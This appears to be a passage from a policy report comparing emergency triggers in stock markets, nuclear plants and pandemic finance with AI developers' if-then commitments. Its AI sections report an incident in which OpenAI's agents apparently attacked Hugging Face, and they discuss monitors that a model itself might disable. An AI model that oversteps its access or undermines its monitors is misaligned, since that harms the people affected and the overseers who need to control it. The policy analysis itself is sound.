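| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reached the same conclusion. According to the abstract in John Lothian News, it also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Both findings come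 from the organisations that run the circuit breakers. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and trading costs rose right after reopening, but that investors also bought more of the hardest-hit stocks and the overall effect was stabilising.

Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts.

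The Working Group also argued that neither 7% nor 13% can have been a magnet, because prices kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This argument is weak because a magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall as they approach a threshold, not where they settle afterwards. The federation's finding about traders holding back is better evidence.

The record suggests that the strength of the effect depends on what investors expect to lose. In 2020, American investors had little reason to rush to sell, because they faced only a 15-minute halt and the next threshold was six points away. In China, a further fall of just two points would lock investors in until the next day. If that is right, the American threshold to worry about is the 20% one, which closes the market for the day. It has never been triggered, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about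 it for lack of data.

Chen's main advice is to set wider thresholds in markets that are already more volatile. Gould (1988) similarly warned in testimony after the 1987 crash that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would be self-defeating. This may be happening in South Korea, where the exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when an index has been down more than 8% for over a minute (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). On 6 November 2026 it did so for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7% within a day only 16 times from 1962 to early 2021.

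Another option is to change what the trigger measures. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a halt tied to volatility rather than to the price level weakens the magnet effect. Chen would go further and have regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. That might produce fewer unnecessary halts, but people would have to agree, while prices were falling, on what counts as disorderly.

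### What an AI trigger has and lacks

Exchanges can automate the decision to halt trading because the index is measured continuously and nobody disputes its value. On 16 March 2020, the index registered a 7% fall one second into the trading day, before most of its stocks had opened. Even then, the argument afterwards was about whether to halt so early, not about the index's value. Halts are also easy to reverse, and a mistaken one delays trading by only 15 minutes, so exchanges could adjust the trigger levels over 24 years without doing lasting damage.

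Some AI triggers come close to this. OpenAI's automatic stop for training jobs that reach the internet depends on a yes-or-no event that software can monitor continuously. The main difference is that anyone can look up the S&P 500, while only OpenAI sees its logs.

Triggers based on what a model can do are much further from being practical. Developers test for abilities only at intervals, and the results have wide margins of error. No exchange would halt trading automatically based on such an uncertain number. Automatic triggers for AI are therefore better suited to security breaches than to dangerous abilities, at least until the tests improve.

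Pausing an AI model also differs from halting trading. A trading halt ends automatically, and the pause itself does much to solve the problem because it gives people time to calm down and find out what is going on. Pausing an AI model only gives investigators time to look for the problem, which would remain after a 15-minute pause. Someone then has to decide when it is safe to restart the model, which can take weeks. Exchanges also control the places where trading happens, but nobody controls every copy of a model once it has been published.

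The exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, and each exchange has to take part in at least two of the tests. While preparing one in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month as the four halts. AI developers could easily rehearse their shutdown and restart procedures in the same way, without first agreeing on how to measure danger.

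## Emergency levels at nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants use a graded trigger, unlike a circuit breaker, which can only halt trading. As conditions at a plant get worse, its staff have to notify more people and get more of them ready to act. Normally, only the top grade leads to an evacuation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has four classes of emergency. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines them roughly as follows.

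| Class | Condition of the plant | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety could decline, or there may be a security threat | Operators prepare for further steps |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities get regular information |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
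| General emergency | Serious core damage has happened or is about to, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Pre-planned protection of the public |

Operators can go straight to a higher class if conditions are bad enough. Power reactors declared seven unusual events, the lowest class, in 2020, and the NRC judged that newer criteria would probably not have required two of them. A mistaken declaration at this level leads to little more than some phone calls. No American plant has declared a general emergency, the highest class, since regulators set the present criteria, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, a page by the industry's trade association, NEI. Like the 20% halt on the stock exchanges, the top level has not been tested outside exercises.

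### From an instrument reading to a public warning

Each class has its own emergency action levels, which the NRC describes as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". They include temperatures, pressures, radiation readings and events such as an armed attack. Under *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant's owner agrees on the first set with state and local governments, and the NRC approves it. The owner and the governments review the levels every year, so officials already understand what an alert means when the plant calls them.

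Many plants adapt an industry template, NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012). The NRC has since accepted a 2024 revision. Part of the template classifies accidents by the state of three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the cooling system, and the containment building. An accident is an alert if either of the first two has failed or may fail, a site area emergency if any two have failed or may fail, and a general emergency if two have failed and the third has failed or may fail. Operators can therefore classify an accident without predicting how much radiation will escape.

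A single reading from a radiation monitor inside the containment building is enough for a general emergency if it passes the highest value on the plant's list. Radiation that strong means that the fuel tubes have broken and their contents have leaked out of the cooling system, so two barriers have failed. The template treats that much radioactive material in the building as a potential failure of the third barrier, the containment building itself.

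| Time limit | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2:15 p.m. | Plant | Classifies and declares the emergency |
| 2:30 p.m. | Plant | Notifies state and local officials, with a recommendation |
| About 2:45 p.m. | State and local officials | Alert the public, if the danger is urgent |
| 3:15 p.m. | Plant | Notifies the NRC, if it hasn't already |

The first two limits are legal requirements. The third is a design target for sirens and phone alerts, and if the accident is developing slowly, officials can take longer to decide. The NRC is last on the list because the people near the plant may have to move.

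The plant might recommend evacuating everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. Under NRC guidance, this recommendation should come with the first notification, though the regulations don't require that. The plant can't order anyone to leave. The governor or another official outside the plant decides, as the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) explains. These officials know the roads and have the legal power to act, and the plant's recommendation gives them the benefit of the engineers' knowledge of the reactor.

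The regulations also forbid operators to treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the problem to avoid a declaration. Operators can still take urgent safety measures first, as long as the delay doesn't prevent officials from protecting the public. Without the ban, operators would have a reason to wait, since a declaration is embarrassing and they might still fix the problem.

The time limits are based on a 1975 study, which assumed that radioactive material could escape as little as 30 minutes after an accident began. If everyone took the full time allowed, the public would get the warning 15 minutes after such a release. Later studies of severe accidents found slower releases, and the NRC has agreed to consider whether officials could use some of the extra time to make better decisions.

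### Three Mile Island

The system grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, during which plant staff, regulators and officials disagreed about what was happening. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. A control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought that the valve had closed and that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The plant declared a site emergency just before 7 a.m. and a general emergency about half an hour later, more than three hours after the accident began.

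The worst confusion came two days later. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem of radiation an hour directly above a plant chimney. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated the same figure for a possible dose on the ground, so they took the reading as confirmation and recommended evacuation, although state radiation experts disagreed. Governor Dick Thornburgh first told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Roughly 140,000 people left, far more than the advice covered. Local planners had plans for only five miles and had to draw up new ones for ten miles and then 20, an area with more than 600,000 people.

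Reform was fairly quick. The NRC began a formal review of emergency planning in June 1979, and draft emergency action levels were out for comment by September, according to the final criteria it wrote with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took over responsibility for planning outside the plants. The resulting rules, published in August 1980, contain 16 planning standards, 15 of which NRC auditors later also counted in FEMA's own rules. The standards cover most of what went wrong in Pennsylvania, including who notifies whom, what the first message contains, and who decides.

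### Planning zones and exercises

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* sets two planning zones around a large reactor. Within about ten miles, people could breathe in radioactive material or receive a dose from a passing cloud, so officials plan to evacuate them or keep them indoors. Within about 50 miles, officials plan to protect food and water. Drawing the zones beforehand saves officials from arguing about boundaries during an accident, though they can still extend protection farther out.

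The plans also include a trigger for updating them. Plant owners estimate how long an evacuation would take and check population growth every year. If growth adds 25% or 30 minutes, whichever is less, to the longest evacuation time, they have to redo the estimate.

Nuclear plants and the state and local governments around them exercise their emergency plans every two years. The NRC evaluates the plant's plan, and FEMA evaluates the state and local plans. The NRC can't issue an operating licence for a new reactor unless it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plans would protect people, and it relies on FEMA's findings for the state and local plans.

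Plant owners send the NRC each exercise scenario 60 days ahead, but participants must not be able to prepare their answers. Over eight years, the scenarios must include an attack on the plant, a rapid jump to one of the two highest emergency classes, and an accident whose release, if any, doesn't require protecting the public. Without accidents of this last kind, staff could learn to recommend an evacuation every time. Evaluators identify weaknesses, which the owner must correct, and the NRC can require a repeat if an exercise doesn't test the plan properly. The main gap is that the public doesn't have to take part. Exercises can test whether the sirens work, but not whether 140,000 people will leave when officials meant to move only a few thousand.

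In July 2026 the NRC proposed smaller zones, with a radius of about two to ten miles for most reactors and no zone beyond the site boundary for the smallest. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* argues that officials should reserve immediate, pre-planned evacuation for the most severe accidents and can often wait for better information. It cites International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) standards, which recommend a zone of 3 to 5 km around large reactors where officials act before any significant release. That comparison is a little selective, because IAEA guidance also includes a second zone of 15 to 30 km where officials prepare to act urgently.

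Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). It was apparently still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule, its first major reactor change under the same presidential order (Hale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

### Fukushima and the cost of evacuating

Japan also had declarations, zones and regular drills when a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The plant's owner told the government at 4:45 p.m. that it could no longer confirm that the reactors were being cooled. The prime minister declared a nuclear emergency at 7:03 p.m., more than two hours later. The government then repeatedly expanded the evacuation zone.

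| Date and time | Order |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 8:50 p.m. | Evacuate within 2 km |
| 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | Evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors to 10 km |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | Evacuate within 10 km |
| 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | Evacuate within 20 km |
| 15 March, 11:00 a.m. | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km |
| 22 April | Leave certain areas beyond 20 km within about a month |

In less than 22 hours the evacuation radius rose tenfold, and the area a hundredfold. Japan had planned for evacuations within 8 to 10 km, so by the second evening officials were improvising. Some families moved several times, and a few went northwest, into the path of the fallout. On 16 March the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles away, five times the radius of its own evacuation planning zone.

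The plan had not allowed for an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear accident at once. The response centre, 5 km from the plant, lost power and communications. It had no filters to keep out radioactive air, and its staff abandoned it on 15 March. A computer system was supposed to predict where the radiation would go, but it needed data from the plant, where the power cut had disabled many of the instruments. Action levels based on plant readings are also of little use when the instruments fail.

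Patients in hospitals and nursing homes fared worst. Staff moved frail patients by bus, sometimes for many hours and without medical care. A parliamentary inquiry found that 60 patients had died from complications of the evacuation by the end of March. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths from the disaster's indirect effects, such as exhaustion and interrupted treatment. That total includes people displaced by the tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation can't account for all of these deaths. United Nations scientists have found no health damage among residents that they could attribute directly to radiation.

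These figures show that an evacuation can kill people, and that an official who orders one as a precaution may be choosing the more dangerous option for a hospital patient. They don't show that everyone should have stayed, since radiation doses were low partly because people left and partly because the wind blew much of the release out to sea.

Thomas McKenna made this argument in a 2020 petition to the NRC. He estimated that displacement after a typical general emergency could kill 12 times as many people as the radiation would, and 15 times as many among elderly residents of care homes. Opponents replied that keeping people indoors was too risky and that the change would reduce the industry's responsibility to victims. The NRC found that evacuations generally save lives, but agreed that prolonged displacement raises death rates among vulnerable people and may kill more of them than the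 radiation would. It did not accept that its guidance would cause excessive evacuations, but it is considering a rule that protective actions should do more good than harm.

Starting an emergency measure and keeping it in place are separate decisions, and both need planning. A few years away from home does much more harm than a few days, yet Japanese officials had planned far more carefully for a short evacuation than for a long one. A plan should specify what evidence would let people return. Otherwise officials may keep an order in place too long, because they will be blamed for lifting it too early, while the harm from keeping it is harder to see.

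### Applying the scheme to AI

The top of the scale, where a reading leads to an order to act, transfers poorly to AI. Reactor engineers know roughly how hot fuel gets before it fails and can calculate what a monitor will read when it does. No comparable theory connects a model's score on a hacking test to the damage the model could do, and researchers disagree about what the tests measure. A given reading also means the same thing as long as the reactor doesn't change, but better tools can make an AI model more capable after its developer has tested it.

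The lower emergency levels transfer better to AI, because a duty to classify and report a problem requires less certainty than an order to act. Suppose that notifying a government office costs a developer $1 million in staff time and legal risk, and that early notice would avert $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. By the cost-loss rule, the developer should notify the office once the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. The single test alarm in the earlier example, with its 15% chance of being real, did not justify withdrawing a model, but it would easily justify notification. However, officials who receive hundreds of weak warnings may start to ignore them.

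Under a notification rule like the nuclear one, staff in the OpenAI breach could still have let the test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026. But if the alert had met an action level, they would have had to classify it within 15 minutes and notify the authorities within another 15. Someone outside the company would then have known about the problem 19 days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and might have identified the attacker sooner.

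An AI scheme would need a substitute for the planning zones, because harm from a model on the internet isn't confined to the area around one site. A contact list of cloud companies, network operators and other likely targets could partly fill that role. The scheme would also need an official who can act when notified. A governor who hears from a nuclear plant already has police, shelters and an evacuation plan, and severity levels for AI incidents would achieve much less if the people notified had no comparable means.

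Nuclear plants can declare an emergency solely because they have lost important control room instruments, even if the reactor seems fine. AI developers could likewise treat a monitoring failure as a reportable event, especially when the monitored model might have caused it. They could adopt this rule without first resolving disagreements about AI capabilities.

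## Pandemic funds released by formula

Officials also need money to act on a warning. Governments usually raise money for epidemics through appeals, in which an affected country asks for help, donors make pledges and the cash arrives later. In the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, getting about $100 million to the countries that needed it took several months, according to NextBillion's *The World Bank’s “pandemic bonds” are designed so investors pay* (2017).

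Waiting is expensive because epidemics can grow exponentially. Ritchie and Plant, writing in April 2020 for the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, cite World Health Organization (WHO) estimates of what an effective response would have cost in 2014. The figure was $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and $490 million a month after that. On average, the cost doubled about every 18 days. A $45 million grant would have covered the first estimate nine times over, but less than a tenth of the last.

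Insurers already had a faster method for natural disasters, parametric insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a measured quantity passes a threshold, without first assessing the damage. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund announced its payment within hours because the trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude. The World Bank wanted something similar for epidemics. In the Bank's *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016), its president promised a system that would get money and experts to outbreaks "before they spin out of control".

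### The bonds and who paid for them

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had a cash window and a much larger insurance window. A steering body could distribute donors' money from the cash window at its discretion, but the insurance window paid only by formula.

The Bank bought the insurance in mid-2017, mostly by selling three-year bonds. Investors got their money back with interest unless an outbreak met the conditions, in which case they lost some or all of it and the money went to the world's poorest countries as grants. The Bank also arranged swaps, contracts under which the other party collects a premium and pays out if the same conditions are met. The figures below come from the World Bank (2017), the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a trade publication's directory.

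| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and Marburg, three other fevers |
| Interest on the bonds | LIBOR + 6.5% | LIBOR + 11.1% |
| Modelled chance of any loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled average loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |

LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate for lending between banks. If the modelled losses are annual, as is usual for such bonds, investors could expect to earn about three percentage points a year above LIBOR after losses. They offered to buy far more bonds than the Bank had for sale. Specialist catastrophe funds took most of Class A, and pension funds took the largest share of Class B. Donors paid the premiums, which totalled $107.2 million, so the countries covered paid nothing.

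### The payout conditions

An outbreak of a new coronavirus had to meet all of these conditions:

- **Waiting period:** at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- **Size:** there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- **Spread:** at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- **Confirmed share:** confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
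- **Growth:** the number of cases in the borrowing countries was rising exponentially.

AIR Worldwide, the company that had modelled the risk, tested for growth by comparing each week's WHO data with the next week's, and reported three days after the second week ended. Ritchie and Plant therefore put the shortest possible wait at more than 14 weeks.

Each condition rules out some false alarms, but requiring all of them makes missing a real emergency more likely. Setting aside the waiting period, if a real emergency had a 90% chance of meeting each of the other five tests in time (counting cases and deaths separately), and the tests were independent, it would have only a 59% chance of meeting all five. The real conditions tended to be met together, so requiring all of them probably reduced the chance by less than this.

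### Ebola, 2018 to 2020

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in its east on 1 August 2018. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first payment for Ebola was $45 million at 250 confirmed deaths, provided that 20 people had also died in a second country. The death toll passed 250 by December.

By June 2019 almost 1,400 people had died, enough for a 60% payout from Class B, or about $90 million including the swaps. The virus had also reached Uganda, but only four people died there, all from a family that had crossed the border for treatment. The epidemic eventually killed more than 2,000 people, and the insurance never paid.

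Ritchie and Plant point out that Uganda may have had more deaths than it recorded. But even with perfect records, the formula would have made help for Congo depend on Uganda failing to contain the virus.

### COVID-19

| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China informs the WHO, the official start | 0 |
| 27 February 2020 | Iran reports 26 deaths, above the level for a second country | 58 |
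| 24 March | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| 9 April | AIR's first report finds insufficient growth | 100 |
| 17 April | AIR's second report finds all conditions met | 108 |
| 27 April | The steering body divides the money among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has been transferred | 274 |

The first growth test may have failed because China counted as a borrowing country, and its falling case numbers could have hidden increases elsewhere. Conor Meenan, a risk finance specialist, warns that the insurance might easily have paid nothing if reported cases had followed a slightly different path (Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*).

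Investors expected the payout more than six weeks before AIR confirmed it. By 2 March, some bids for Class B bonds were as low as 5 cents on the dollar.

The insurance released $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, which was all of Class B and a sixth of Class A. The average country got about $3 million. The World Bank notes that eligible countries had only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the conditions were met, so the payout could look early to them. Meenan replies that 59 countries had reported those cases, and that other measures would have shown a severe crisis much sooner. The Bank still took another five months to finish transferring the money.

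### Criticism and the Bank's defence

The best-known critic was Olga Jonas, an economist who had coordinated the Bank's work on pandemic flu and later moved to Harvard. She argued in *Nature* that making the bonds attractive to investors had meant "designing them to reduce the probability of payout" (quoted in GlobalCapital, *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). She would have spent the money on detecting and responding to disease, citing Bank analyses that put the annual return on basic human and animal health systems at 25% to 88% (Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*).

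Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, answered that the facility filled a gap between the initial outbreak and the arrival of large-scale relief (Financial Advisor's *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out*). The cash window, meant for outbreaks that didn't meet the formula, paid $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019. The money moved within days of the steering body's approval. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) adds that the insurance was always meant for epidemics in several countries, and that critics should therefore have attacked that choice rather than the details of the trigger.

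The cash window is the stronger part of this defence. The insurance did not fill the gap that Chawla described, because the Bank had committed about $10 billion of new money for COVID-19 before the bonds paid. The payout is weak evidence that the insurance was a good purchase, even though it exceeded the premiums by almost $90 million. Ritchie and Plant compare this reasoning to judging a lottery ticket by the fact that it won. *Consider inequality* reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions.

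Jonas may have been wrong about who wanted the strict conditions, though. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth test, since it made their risk harder to understand. He thinks cost is a more likely reason, because a policy that pays out less often has lower premiums.

The Bank had planned a second version but let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the whole facility in April 2021. Its fact sheet gives no reason. The Devex opinion piece *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* objected to the decision being made during a pandemic. But the financial case for stopping was strong. Ritchie and Plant estimate that the Bank was paying about $36 million a year to insure against a loss of about $430 million. Its lending and grants had changed by more than that in eight of the previous nine years, so it could have carried the risk itself.

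### Basis risk

Basis risk is the chance that a formula's payout does not match the actual loss. This includes payouts without a matching loss and losses without a payout.

Malawi had drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency. The government declared a disaster in April 2016, with millions of people short of food, but the insurer's model showed too little damage for a payout. The main error was in the model's crop assumption rather than the rainfall data. The model was based on a slow-growing maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster-growing one that needed rain at different times. After correcting the assumption, the insurer agreed to pay about $8 million, which arrived in early 2017.

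People sometimes disagree about whether a formula has failed. Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus. Nineteen patients die within three weeks, and the twentieth dies a week later, when nobody else is still ill. Investors could call the payout a false alarm, but the government could reasonably use it to cover what it had already spent.

The usual remedy is to keep some money outside the formula, as the cash window did. That brings back the delays and politics of a human decision, but only for part of the money.

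### Money released by judgement or forecast

Human decisions can be quick when the money has already been set aside. The WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours on the judgement of its own staff.

Anticipatory finance releases money even earlier, before the harm occurs, when a forecast passes an agreed threshold. In July 2020 the UN's emergency fund released about $5 million for floods in Bangladesh within hours of such a forecast, and families received cash before the water peaked. This works well for floods because river levels are predictable several days ahead, but nobody can yet forecast a new epidemic that well.

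The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, now relies mainly on judgement. Under its *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), the main trigger is a WHO declaration of an international health emergency. The declaration only requires staff to call a board meeting within three weeks, and the board then decides whether to act. Projects then have up to three weeks to ask for changes to their grants, and a decision should take another week or two. The process can therefore take eight weeks before any money moves. Had these rules applied in 2020, approval could have come by 26 March, three weeks before the bonds triggered.

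Because this trigger depends on a committee, it can be as late as a badly designed formula. In the Ebola epidemic of 2018, the WHO did not declare an international emergency until July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. Its advisers had three times declined to recommend a declaration.

The WHO was much faster in 2026. Congo announced a new Ebola outbreak on 15 May, according to allAfrica's *The African Development Bank Group to Provide $13 Million* (2026), and the WHO declared an emergency two days later. By 2 June the Pandemic Fund's board had made up to $220.6 million available (allAfrica, 2026). Counting from 15 May, the old insurance could not have paid before late August.

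About four fifths of that sum came from projects already under way, so some of the speed was achieved by taking money from longer-term work. Appeals still raised money slowly. A joint plan by the WHO and Africa's public health agency sought $518 million for June to November (WHO (2026)), but by 18 June donors had delivered less than 10% of what they had pledged, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). The World Bank Group had committed $426.6 million by mid-October (RNA News' *World Bank Group expands ongoing support for Ebola response in DRC* (2026)), more than twice what its bonds had paid for COVID-19.

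The vaccine alliance Gavi runs another fund, which sets aside up to $500 million to buy vaccines early in an emergency. A committee makes the final decision there too, and Madhav and colleagues say this could make it hard for countries to predict which outbreaks will qualify.

### Triggers that wait for confirmed harm

Confirmed deaths suit a contract because they are hard to dispute, but they reflect the outbreak as it was weeks earlier. Suppose infections double every week and deaths occur three weeks after infection. When the 250th person dies, the outbreak is eight times as large as when that person caught the disease, and if officials then spend two weeks confirming that it is growing, it will be 32 times as large.

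Lowering the death threshold would help, but a fixed waiting period would still delay the money. If a crisis grew as fast as the 2014 cost estimates did, the set-back formula would put the threshold for a 14-week delay at about a fortieth of the danger level. Counts of confirmed deaths would rarely be reliable that early.

A better design pays in stages. A single laboratory-confirmed case could release a small sum for testing and contact tracing, and larger sums could wait for stronger evidence. This follows the cost-loss rule, since a small payment made by mistake wastes little. Some early money should also go to places the disease hasn't reached. The World Bank's facility excluded countries without cases, even if they bordered an outbreak.

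A fund for AI emergencies could pay for outside investigators, replacement computers for hospitals, or staff to remove copies of a model from rented machines. It could make its first payment once a breach of a security boundary is confirmed, before anyone has counted victims. Requiring confirmed damage in two countries would repeat the mistake made with Ebola, when pandemic insurance paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country.

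Even a fast payment might come too late for the first response. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage to Hugging Face within 13 hours, and the WHO's fund aims to pay within 24. For events like that, a government would need responders already under contract, and the fund could cover the weeks of investigation and repair afterward.

The rules on who gets paid would also affect how soon anyone reports a problem. Madhav and colleagues argue that predictable money encourages countries to look for outbreaks and disclose them. Paying the victims of an AI incident could do the same. Paying the developer responsible might encourage it to disclose sooner, but would also weaken its incentive to be careful.

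## AI developers' if-then commitments and what happened when thresholds were reached

Several AI developers have set themselves triggers through if-then commitments. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, Karnofsky sets out the parts of such a commitment, including a promise to delay release or development if the safeguards aren't ready. His main example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons.

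| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Tripwire capability | The model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| Test | Anything from exam questions to trials in which novices attempt a harmless equivalent |
| Safeguards | Determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights |
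| Deadline | Before the developer deploys or even stores such a model |
| Who decides | The developer, unless a regulator enforces the commitment |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so the example covers theft of the weights as well as use of the model.

The test is hard to specify. Ideally, researchers would ask capable people without expertise to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group working without it, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky suggests having novices attempt a safe task of similar difficulty, or having a human expert play the model in a chat window. Researchers would see where the expert's advice helped most and turn those conversations into questions for real models. In 2024 most evaluators used still simpler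 tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

A developer can't test a finished model without storing it, so by the time a test reveals the tripwire capability, the developer may already have broken the commitment. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to pause when warning signs appear, and suggests adding a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show the capability is near.

Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is political, because people who expect dangerous models within a year and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment. The second group thinks it will require little beyond the testing. A commitment also gives a company a schedule for building safeguards. Anthropic, for example, said that several of its teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards before a model needed them.

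### From voluntary policies to legal requirements

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. Around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to have frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR has since listed twelve published frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

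The three early policies differed in how strictly they bound the companies. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI would stop developing any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind kept more discretion. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests.

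The EU and California now require large developers to publish a framework. OpenAI has a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the laws' thresholds for computing power. The Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels, can go beyond what the laws require, and the company can still rewrite it.

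### What the thresholds are now

OpenAI applies its two levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

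Anthropic's current policy, version 3.3 from May 2026, revised the threshold for helping to produce novel chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for AI research is whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers of version 3.0 weren't sure what had to double, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. If researchers write twice as much code but still wait for the same computers to run their experiments, their productivity could double while progress speeds up much less.

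Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and version 3.0 added harmful manipulation of people.

### Anthropic's 2025 safeguards

Anthropic modeled its early policy on biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Level 3, or ASL-3, required protection against people misusing a model to build weapons and against theft of the model's weights.

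In May 2025 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with these safeguards active. The company had ruled out dangerous help with weapons for earlier models, but its tests of Claude Opus 4 did not give it enough confidence to do so again. Anthropic treated that uncertainty as sufficient reason to activate the safeguards, although the tests had not established that the model could give such help.

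Much of the work was already under way, so staff did not have to scramble. In October 2024 Anthropic had described a plan with four layers: limits on who gets access, software that screens requests and answers as they appear, slower checks of past conversations, and a rapid response to new ways of getting around the rules. Because of the threshold, staff had had a target to work towards for at least seven months. This is the best example so far of an if-then commitment working as its supporters hoped.

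On 14 May, about a week before the activation, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the exception had applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and no company can easily stop a skilled employee who is determined to steal, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

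### Trouble ruling things out

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance during the policy's first year and found several lapses. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The policy also called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of training, but Anthropic couldn't tell from one group of tests whether the buffer was there.

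Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at much risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That is reasonable, but at the doubling time METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons would more than triple between tests.

The threshold for AI research caused more difficulty. Anthropic had split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to set out the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

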